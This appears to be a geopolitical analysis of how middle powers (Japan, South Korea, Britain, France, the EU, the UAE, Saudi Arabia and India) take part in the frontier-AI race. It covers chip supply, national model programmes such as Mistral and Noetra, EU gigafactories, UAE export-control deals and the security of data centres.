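Rapidus is Japan's attempt to reduce its dependence on foreign chip factories. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony, NEC and SoftBank, founded it in 2022, and IBM supplied much of the underlying technology. Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in fiscal 2027. TSMC began mass-producing chips of this generation in 2025, so Rapidus will be about two years behind even if it keeps to its schedule. In late 2025, METI put its total planned support for Rapidus at about 2.9 trillion yen, nearly three times the ceiling for Noetra.

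Rapidus's chips could eventually go into Japanese AI systems, but the company needs foreign customers to fill its expensive factory, and American chip designers are obvious candidates. The project would therefore add to the supply available to the leading AI developers. It could also make the world less dependent on Taiwan, which would limit the damage to chip supplies if China attacked the island.

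American AI companies are well established in Japan. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. Japan's Digital Agency agreed in October 2025 to offer civil servants a tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. SoftBank has a joint venture with OpenAI that sells AI systems to Japanese businesses.

SoftBank's telecom subsidiary helped found Noetra, but SoftBank Group owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and is one of the main investors in Stargate. The group would lose money if Noetra seriously hurt OpenAI. Its investment in OpenAI has also done far more to speed up frontier AI development than a Japanese robotics model is likely to do.

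### Dealing with Washington and Beijing

The United States has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and both countries rely on its nuclear weapons for protection. In 2025 trade deals, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Japan promised $550 billion. South Korea's pledge is about a hundred times its government's planned stake in frontier AI. These ties make it even harder for either government to use its supply position against the United States.

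China is harder for South Korea and Japan to manage because it is both a rival of their ally, the United States, and a very large customer. Samsung and SK Hynix own memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in some equipment. Washington ended their standing permission at the end of 2025 and approved shipments for 2026 only. Since December 2024, American rules have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, even if a Korean company makes it. Largely because of Washington's decisions, this memory, South Korea's best-known contribution to the AI race, goes overwhelmingly to the American side.

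In July 2023 Japan introduced its own restrictions, requiring licences for exports of 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. The rules do not name China, but they followed American pressure and covered much of what the United States had restricted in October 2022. Japanese companies could still sell many less advanced machines to China, which accounted for more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. China can also put pressure on Japan. In January 2026, during a dispute about Taiwan, it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces and their suppliers.

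The two countries treat Chinese open-weight models differently. Seoul disqualified Naver Cloud from its contest for using a Chinese encoder, although Korean companies outside the contest can still build on Chinese models. In 2025, the Japanese developers ELYZA and ABEJA both released Japanese-language models made by further training Qwen. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, an outline of the Noetra project, warns that Japan's specialised models rely on foreign ones and that the country's digital trade deficit will grow.

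In Japan, Noetra will publish its trained weights while the project is still running so that other developers can use them. South Korea's stricter rule makes its models more expensive, but it forces the teams to learn every stage of training, so they could continue if China stopped releasing weights. That makes South Korea more independent and a more credible future competitor than a country whose developers only adapt other people's models.

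### Whether they push the leaders

Most of the visible pressure comes from the leaders and falls on South Korea. The ministry started a second, much larger project because of Anthropic's Mythos preview, and the contest's 95% target rises with every foreign release. Korean officials do describe a race. Digital Today's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* reports that their national plan aims for the country to become "one of the world's three leading AI powers". But a country can reach third place without overtaking the United States or China.

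There is no public sign that an American company has released a model earlier, or tested it less, because of a Korean rival. Such a reaction is unlikely soon, because the planned Korean hardware would be a small share of the world's compute. If each Vera Rubin processor did the work of ten H100s, South Korea's 10,000 would equal about 0.6% of the compute installed worldwide at the end of 2025. If world compute keeps growing at its recent rate, their share would fall to about 0.1% by mid-2027, and Noetra's cluster would have a similar share when it opens a year later.

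Motif 3 is the best evidence that South Korea could matter more than those shares suggest. Its developer, a startup with a small research team, reached tenth place on an international index, ahead of larger Korean companies with more state support. The frontier project will have ten times as many processors as each team in the contest, and it is meant to compete with China's best open models. If it succeeded, Chinese developers could lose users to it and have a reason to release new models faster. This effect is plausible but would probably be small, because those developers already compete with one another and with American companies.

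Noetra is even less likely to make the leading AI companies speed up. A better robot model might worry companies that build robots, but it wouldn't threaten OpenAI's or Anthropic's lead in general-purpose systems. The project could still support AI progress indirectly by publishing research and buying Nvidia chips, though Nvidia has much larger customers.

South Korean and Japanese sales of memory, materials and chip-making machines speed up the leaders in frontier AI far more than either country's model programme does. These sales don't depend on the model programmes, so ending the programmes would not reduce the two countries' largest contribution to the AI race.

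The balance would change if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop frontier training. South Korea could then use its chips and its engineers' experience of training models from scratch to approach a frontier that was no longer moving, as the follower does in Gan's model. Japan would have a cluster large enough to raise similar worries, even if Noetra had built it for robots. A lasting pause would need South Korea and Japan to limit their own training too.

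## Case study: Britain, France and the European Union

Apart from the Netherlands, European countries sell much less to American AI companies than South Korea does, so their governments have looked for other ways to influence frontier AI. Britain tests foreign companies' models and seeks their investment. France backs its own developer, Mistral AI. The European Union sets rules for anyone selling AI to its roughly 450 million people, and has started to subsidise data centres.

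### Britain after DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for more than $500 million. Many people at the time saw the deal as a vote of confidence in British AI. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, now considers it a "major strategic loss". DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Its researchers now help build Gemini, Google's frontier model.

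It is doubtful that DeepMind would have done as well under British ownership, which weakens the case for calling it a lost national asset. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018 alone, roughly what Google had paid for the company, and it is hard to name a British investor or ministry that would have covered such losses for years. Without Google, it might have stayed small or sold itself to another American company.

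DeepMind's founders cared about safety and made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. They later spent years asking for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Britain may therefore have lost a fairly cautious frontier developer, although a separate DeepMind would also have been another competitor for Google.

Chatham House recommends that governments give themselves the power to block foreign takeovers of strategically important AI companies. Britain has had this power since January 2022, when the National Security and Investment Act came into force. Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. But blocking a sale does not fund the company, and a start-up that needs billions of pounds for chips may have no British buyer.

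American companies provide most of the large investments. When Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The United States suspended the deal three months later during a trade dispute. According to Chatham House, the Labour government had pledged to regulate AI but focused instead on securing American investment and bringing business conditions closer to those in the United States.

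Britain's public computing capacity is far smaller. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Together they make up around 0.03% of the compute installed worldwide at the end of 2025. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030, but the world total would grow much faster if it continued at its recent rate.

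Britain is stronger in AI talent. Its universities train many researchers, and DeepMind's presence in London has helped attract research offices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The government can therefore hire experienced people for its AI Security Institute without persuading them to move to Britain.

The British state today controls its public supercomputers, the institute, the takeover law, and the planning and grid decisions that data centres need, but no frontier model. It could hinder Google DeepMind's work in London, but Google could respond by moving that work to California.

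### Mistral's models and money

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. The company released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, that September, with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text.

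Mistral's funding has grown quickly too. It raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, and €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML. Samsung led the next round a year later, which raised €3 billion and nearly doubled the company's valuation, to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the other investors, who include Nvidia, several American venture-capital firms, the state of Luxembourg and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank.

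Companies from the Netherlands and South Korea led the last two funding rounds of France's national champion. These investments did not result from a treaty or summit. The €3 billion is about as much as the South Korean government plans to invest in its own frontier AI project.

French ministers have offered AI companies electricity, land and capital. Nuclear plants generate about two-thirds of France's electricity, and in 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. That surplus averages about 10 gigawatts, or a third of the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Data centres could not use all of it, because much of the surplus comes when demand is low. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government identified 35 sites suitable for data centres, and the state-owned power company EDF offered some of its land with grid connections.

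At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Most of it was private money for data centres, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Bpifrance separately promised up to €10 billion for AI companies by 2029. These plans would do more to bring data centres to France than to help it build its own AI, since the owners of the data centres could rent them to American developers.

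So far, Mistral needs little of this electricity. It trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral says the cluster had 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Training took about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. Each processor can perform at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Running 3,800 of them at full speed for 60 days would give about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but training runs often achieve less than half that speed. Large 4 therefore probably used well under the 10²⁶ operations at which Schwab and colleagues would stop counting France as a middle power.

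Like Noetra, Mistral depends on Nvidia for its chips. Brookings notes that Mistral also relies increasingly on Microsoft for financing and customers, and on renting out computing capacity. Microsoft made its first investment, of €15 million, in 2024 and began selling Mistral's models through its cloud service. Brookings sees this reliance as a sign of how hard it is for a European model developer to survive by itself. The dependence has limits, because Microsoft cannot withdraw models whose weights customers have already downloaded. Large 4's licence allows free commercial use, but companies offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Mistral.

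### How close Large 4 is to the frontier

The best independent comparison comes from the Intelligence Index, which also covers the Korean models. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the index, published a harder version in October 2026. The score for Large 4 comes from the company's *Mistral* page, which uses a slightly later revision.

| Model | Country | Weights public in late October 2026? | Index score |
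|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | No | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Yes | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | Yes | 5 |

Mistral Large 4 is much better than Mistral Medium 3.5, but it trails the best American models by more than 30 points and scores below Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. It is much closer to the best Chinese models with public weights. Nobody appears to have estimated how many months it is behind the frontier.

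*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) calls the preview of Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, based on its score of 38 on an earlier version of the index. But South Korea's Motif 3 had scored 47 in August. Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index in between, so the two scores do not show which model is better.

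Large 4 does best at programming. Nolan reports that it scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral says Large 4 leads all open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the AI's changes to their code. Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis measured 28% for a recent version of the DeepSeek model in its own set-up, so Mistral's lead may depend on which version of that model is tested and how the test is run.

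Maier (2026) concludes in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Large 4 is the strongest open-weight model from outside China but only middling overall, which is fair. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, was more excited, calling the release "a pivotal moment in the global AI race". Large 4 is an impressive result for so few chips. Like the Korean models, it is more likely to put competitive pressure on Chinese developers of open models than on OpenAI or Anthropic, particularly in coding.

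### The gigafactories

The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025, hoping to mobilise €200 billion for AI. This included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies and scientists could train advanced models. The Commission initially planned four, then five. After many consortia expressed interest, it raised the number to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

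The EU's tender for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites. About half would come from the EU budget and the rest from member states, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. Each site should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The first should open around mid-2028.

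Brookings notes that less public money is now committed than in the original announcement, even though there are more sites to fund. Only about €1 billion had been committed when the tender launched, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

The budget looks too small for the plan. Dividing €30 billion among seven sites gives each about €4.3 billion. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin processor costs $55,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $5.5 billion, or about €4.8 billion, excluding buildings, networking and power. Private investors would have to contribute more than the Commission's minimum, or the operators would have to buy cheaper chips or build fewer sites.

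If all seven sites opened in mid-2028 with Rubin processors, each equivalent to ten H100s, they would have about 2% of the world's AI compute, assuming the total keeps growing at its recent rate. Europe would still not rival the United States, but a single site would have about 26 times as many processors as Mistral used for Large 4, and they would be newer. If one developer could reserve most of a site for several months, it could train a far larger model than any European company has so far. Such a reservation is less likely because the Commission wants the sites to serve many users.

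### Borrowing and choosing sites

Brookings suggests a European "Strategic AI Bond" to raise much more money. The EU could probably find buyers. In a 2023 working paper that Brookings cites, International Monetary Fund staff argued that investor demand for a common European safe asset is strong enough for the EU to issue a lot of debt without raising overall borrowing costs.

Getting member states to agree would be harder. The EU's seven-year budget needs the approval of every government, so one country can block it. Each country must also ratify changes to the EU's sources of revenue, which would help to repay the debt, in most cases through its parliament. The EU has not agreed a new source of revenue large enough to support another big borrowing programme. It must also start repaying its pandemic recovery debt in 2028, when the next budget begins.

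Opponents would probably also go to court. Germany's constitutional court allowed the EU's pandemic borrowing in 2022 partly because it was temporary and tied to an emergency, and that reasoning would be hard to apply to a long-term AI programme. Governments can still agree to common debt when they feel enough urgency, as EU leaders did in December 2025 when they decided to borrow €90 billion to support Ukraine. They have not so far treated AI with the same urgency.

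Countries also argue over where to build the gigafactories, because the host gets the construction work and many of the jobs. Power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. A purely commercial developer might choose the places with the cheapest reliable electricity, perhaps France or the Nordic countries. But governments elsewhere would be reluctant to pay for data centres that mostly benefited French or Swedish regions. Spreading the chips across seven sites lets more countries benefit, but leaves fewer chips at each site.

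### What a joint laboratory would cost

The gigafactories would provide computing power, but no organisation would be responsible for using it to build a frontier model. Several proposals, including the Oxford blueprint, would create one. Chatham House describes growing interest in a jointly governed model organised like Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers, but it does not expect the EU to become a frontier leader. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

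Brookings proposes starting with a shared project around Noetra's work on robots and adding members later. It expects a serious shared effort in industrial AI to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, including spending on energy, chips and adoption by industry. That is much more than a laboratory would cost, but the programme would also be much broader.

| Project | Approximate cost |
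|---|---|
| Mistral's 2026 funding round | $3.4 billion |
| South Korea's frontier project | $12 billion |
| Seven EU gigafactories | $34 billion |
| "CERN for AI", first three years | $34–40 billion |
| One future frontier training run, as projected by OpenAI's chief executive | $100 billion |
| Shared industrial-AI programme proposed by Brookings | Several hundred billion dollars |
| Expected capital spending by five American companies in 2026 | Over $700 billion |

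A laboratory with $40 billion could train good models and employ excellent researchers, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier for long if a single training run cost $100 billion.

A new project's organisation would matter nearly as much as its budget. Airbus had its own balance sheet, a product to deliver and airlines that placed binding orders. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a finished product. Gaia-X never produced a European competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings recommends that members get access in proportion to what they contribute, and that a supermajority approve large spending decisions so that no country can hold up the rest.

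### A careful developer or another racer

Supporters of a joint laboratory can argue that a public institution could put safety ahead of profit. It could publish safety methods for others to copy and hold back an AI model without worrying about its share price. The cautious public entrant in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can make private rivals more careful, but none of the European budgets would give a laboratory a realistic chance of reaching the most advanced AI first.

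A laboratory well behind the frontier could still help in other ways if it had a capable model. Some safety research requires access to a large model's weights and training process, which outside researchers rarely get from American companies. A public laboratory could give them this access to its own model. It could also train people who later worked for regulators and testing institutes, so that governments relied less on what developers told them.

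Critics worry about how governments would react once the laboratory fell behind. Franklin (2026) argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that an American lead would make China speed up in a desperate attempt to close the gap. European ministers could react the same way after spending €35 billion. They would have to explain to voters why the public model was worse than a commercial one, and extra safety tests would be easy to cut. The officials in RAND Europe's exercises already found it awkward to act against an AI company their own government had funded.

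The number of developers also depends on whether existing ones merge into the joint laboratory. If Mistral and other national projects did, there would be fewer teams to coordinate, which Armstrong and colleagues generally consider safer. If they carried on separately, the laboratory would be one more competitor. The second outcome is more likely, because the Brookings proposal would let members keep their national projects and France would be very unlikely to give up Mistral.

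A European laboratory with tens of billions of euros would probably have little effect on how fast the leading companies move. It would be most useful if its founders made safety research its main purpose and judged it by that research instead of its leaderboard rank. The danger would grow if it caught up with those companies or published the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

### Testing, a national company or market size

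Britain's approach is the cheapest. When the government announced its testing institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, about 4% of what Mistral raised in a single round. The institute examines the leading companies' models, where most of the danger is likely to arise first. But its access depends on those companies' cooperation, and a government that wants their investment may hesitate to demand more access.

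A national AI company costs much more and has almost no direct influence on the leading AI developers. Mistral gives France the same kind of fallback that South Korea wants from its own models, but also a reason to oppose strict rules. Mistral was less than a year old when, according to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness.

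The EU can make its rules compulsory for anyone who wants to sell there, which is why Franklin favours using market access to spread safety requirements. Public authorities in the EU also buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so they could require safety conditions in their contracts. But few countries have copied the EU's AI rules so far, and fear of American retaliation has made the EU more cautious. Market access also gives the EU less control over a model that a company uses only internally, for example to speed up its research.

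British testing and the EU's market size would be more effective together. Britain has experienced testers but cannot force companies to act on their findings, while the EU can fine companies but has less experience testing frontier models. The British institute could easily share its results with the EU. But companies might then give the institute less access, because anything it found could lead to a fine.

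## Case study: the United Arab Emirates and countries courted by both sides

The United Arab Emirates, a country of about 11 million people, has cheap energy and a very large amount of state money to invest. Its government used both to obtain American AI chips and gave up its AI links with China in return. Kazakhstan and several other countries are still trying to work with both superpowers.

### G42 and the break with China

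G42, founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, is the Emirates' main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls it. In its early years G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and its investment fund owned shares in ByteDance, which created TikTok. American officials worried that anything they let G42 buy would end up in China.

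In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It had sold its Chinese shareholdings by early 2024. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, with the backing of the US and UAE governments.

The Emirati state made a similar bargain when President Trump visited in May 2025. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Chinese ties had probably strengthened its bargaining position, since it could offer Washington to cut them.

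### What Abu Dhabi has built

During the same visit, the two governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

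| Part of the campus | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 5 GW | Planned |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Under construction |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | Built, but still being prepared for use |
| In operation | None | Commissioning has just begun |

The last two rows rely on Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The Emirates does have AI chips running elsewhere in the country. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that it had installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 processors. G42's data-centre subsidiary is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, another of the seven emirates, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

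The first two buildings would add about 0.7% to the power capacity that the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. That is small for the United States but large for a middle power. It is 20 times the capacity of the cluster Mistral used to train Large 4, and more than Japan plans for Noetra.

The full 5 GW would equal 17% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, though other countries will have built much more by the time it could open. It could also use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Supplying that much would require new power stations, even in a country with abundant energy.

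### From licences to a list of approved buyers

At first, the US government decided on chip sales to the Emirates one licence at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The chips had to operate under security controls that G42 had developed and the Commerce Department had approved (The Star, *US opens advanced chip gateway to G42*, 2025).

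The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, went much further in July 2026. It gave these recipients in the Emirates access to advanced AI chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

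All other buyers still need a licence. Approved companies can't pass chips on to end users who aren't on the list, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

BIS also moved the Emirates into a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, that can receive many sensitive goods more easily. The Emirates is the only member outside the international export-control regimes, in which states agree on what to restrict, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

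G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a new notice, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. To keep the approval, G42 and Core42 must "become US companies", a phrase that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says BIS did not define. This change would probably put more of G42 under US law, but Sheikh Tahnoun could still control the company. It would also seem to conflict with the UAE's goal of sovereign AI.

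American critics think Washington gave too much away. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), mentions an Emirati commitment to match AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure, but the UAE had already made that commitment in 2025. The bureau also cited Emirati support during the American and Israeli war with Iran, so the easier rules may partly have been a reward for military help.

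### Falcon and K2

The Emirates also trains its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon family. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, was among the best open-weight models when it came out in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 4% of the threshold at which Schwab and colleagues would stop calling the Emirates a middle power.

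The institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, then turned to smaller models. The largest version of Falcon-H1, released in 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence develops the K2 models, which are unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it on Alibaba's Qwen, four months after the government had agreed to cut AI ties with China. The university released a second version in January 2026, based on a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained itself.

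None of these models puts the Emirates near the frontier. The new campus could change that, because even a tenth of Stargate UAE would have ten times the power capacity that Mistral used for Large 4. G42 would still need enough researchers and American permission to keep using the chips. For now, the Emirates affects frontier AI mainly by hosting and financing other people's work.

### Who could take the models

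Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced AI models. If those models run in Abu Dhabi, their weights must be stored there too. American companies could avoid this by keeping their best models in the United States and answering Emirati requests over the internet, though responses would be slightly slower.

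The Emirati government could seize a data centre on its territory, but getting a working model out would be harder. Companies can encrypt stored weights, and Nvidia's newer chips can protect them while a model is running. However, someone who can open the machines has more ways to defeat those protections than a hacker abroad does.

The government has little reason to try at present, because it would lose its supply of chips and endanger its military relationship with the United States. It would have more reason if the model were so capable that whoever held it no longer needed further shipments of chips. Export controls therefore give the least protection to the models that would be most dangerous to lose.

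Theft by another country seems more likely. Chinese or Iranian agents could recruit an employee or break into the network. If guarding weights matters more than restricting hardware, as Gan's model suggests, one badly guarded site could undo much of the benefit of chip controls.

A Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi through a customer that concealed its identity, without stealing anything or removing the hardware from the building. Freifeld reports that the possibility that G42 would serve Chinese customers was one reason its earlier licences were controversial in Washington.

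### Who enforces the conditions

BIS can punish companies that divert chips, and Morgan Lewis notes that BIS's general rules on prohibited users and uses still apply to approved buyers. But under the licence system, officials could examine each large sale and refuse the next one if something looked wrong. Now their main options are to prosecute after the event or remove a company from the list, which would cause a diplomatic dispute. G42's deadline in April 2027 gives them one more opportunity to set conditions.

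The Trump family's business interests complicate enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Sheikh Tahnoun secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected with the family. MGX, the Emirati state-backed AI investor, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). BIS has promised to "favorably review" licence applications for chips going to MGX. Congress or an independent auditor has good reason to check how BIS enforces the export rules, although none of this proves that the deals influenced them.

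The conditions described by Morgan Lewis and by Egan and colleagues mostly concern who receives the chips and what might leak to other countries. They don't require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before training or running it in the Emirates. G42 has published a safety framework, but nobody outside the company has to approve its decisions.

The exemption for government agencies now lets the Emirati armed forces import advanced AI chips without a licence, which could help the country defend itself against Iran. The Emirates is a monarchy without competitive national elections, so the chips could also help a small ruling group monitor and control the population, a local version of the authoritarian lock-in that Barnett and Scher fear.

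### Whether Emirati energy and money speed up American labs

The effect of the campus on the race depends on whether American developers are short of chips or of sites with power to run them. If they lack powered sites, one in Abu Dhabi lets them train or serve models sooner. If they lack chips, those sent to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to Texas or somewhere else, and total computing capacity hardly changes. Both shortages exist, so the campus probably adds some capacity, but less than its size suggests.

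Emirati money has a more direct effect. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as the American Stargate project. Developers can spend this money on chips and researchers wherever they like, and the Emirates has promised more for American data centres. OpenAI and its competitors have many other investors and would continue without MGX, but the Emirates is helping to pay for the race on a scale that few middle powers can match.

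### Data centres as targets

The war with Iran began in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. The campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

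The Emirates has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its close relationship with the United States did not stop Iran from hitting American companies' data centres there. A government that wanted to slow American AI without bombing the United States might see sites in the Gulf as easier targets. An attack could still draw the United States into a war, especially if it killed American staff or soldiers nearby.

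The Emirates is now revising its plans, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Most of them expect the later phases to become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, interceptors against drones and missiles, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much the changes might cost or how long they might delay the project.

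Spreading out the chips would make it harder to destroy them all in one attack, which would reduce the temptation to attack. But it would also create more places to guard against theft. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit training, inspectors would have more trouble counting chips in scattered underground sites than on one large campus.

### Saudi Arabia and India

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but less favourable access to chips. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's price, 6 GW would cost about $180 billion, so the first round would cover less than 2% of that. Saudi Arabia did not get the Emirates' new export status in July, although Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati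 arrangement to become the template for others in the Gulf.

India is in a stronger position because of its market and engineers. AI companies want its hundreds of millions of internet users, and Google announced a $15 billion data-centre project there in October 2025. The government also subsidises tens of thousands of processors for Indian researchers and startups. An American company that lost access to Abu Dhabi would lose a host and an investor, but if it lost access to India it would also lose one of its largest groups of users. India can therefore bargain for longer before choosing a side, though it already takes part in the American-led supply-chain group.

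### Pax Silica

The United States launched that group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Emirates joined a month later, and by September 2026 there were 24 signatories, including the EU. They cooperate on minerals, chips, data centres and other parts of the AI supply chain, partly so that China cannot cut them off.

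The projects so far are fairly modest. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports examples from Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of them, including $50 million for a logistics system in Panama and a manufacturing course designed with Stanford University.

In June 2026 a wider group of 35 countries signed the American-led AI Opportunity Statement. Describing the administration's approach, Helberg said there was "no ceiling to technology" (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026). The administration treats AI mainly as a source of growth to spread among partners, so neither Pax Silica nor the statement is a likely place to negotiate limits on frontier training.

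Pax Silica may still help with security. In November, the United States and nine partners, including the Emirates, India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer of sensitive AI technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Better protection of model weights would reduce the risk of misuse but could widen the gap between the blocs.

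### China's alternative

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. It has 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes it as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, still attended the launch and said every country needed "a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

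WAICO's founding agreement calls for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. WAICO emphasizes safety more than Pax Silica does, but there is no sign yet that it will test Chinese models or restrict their release. Few of its members have the expertise to do so themselves.

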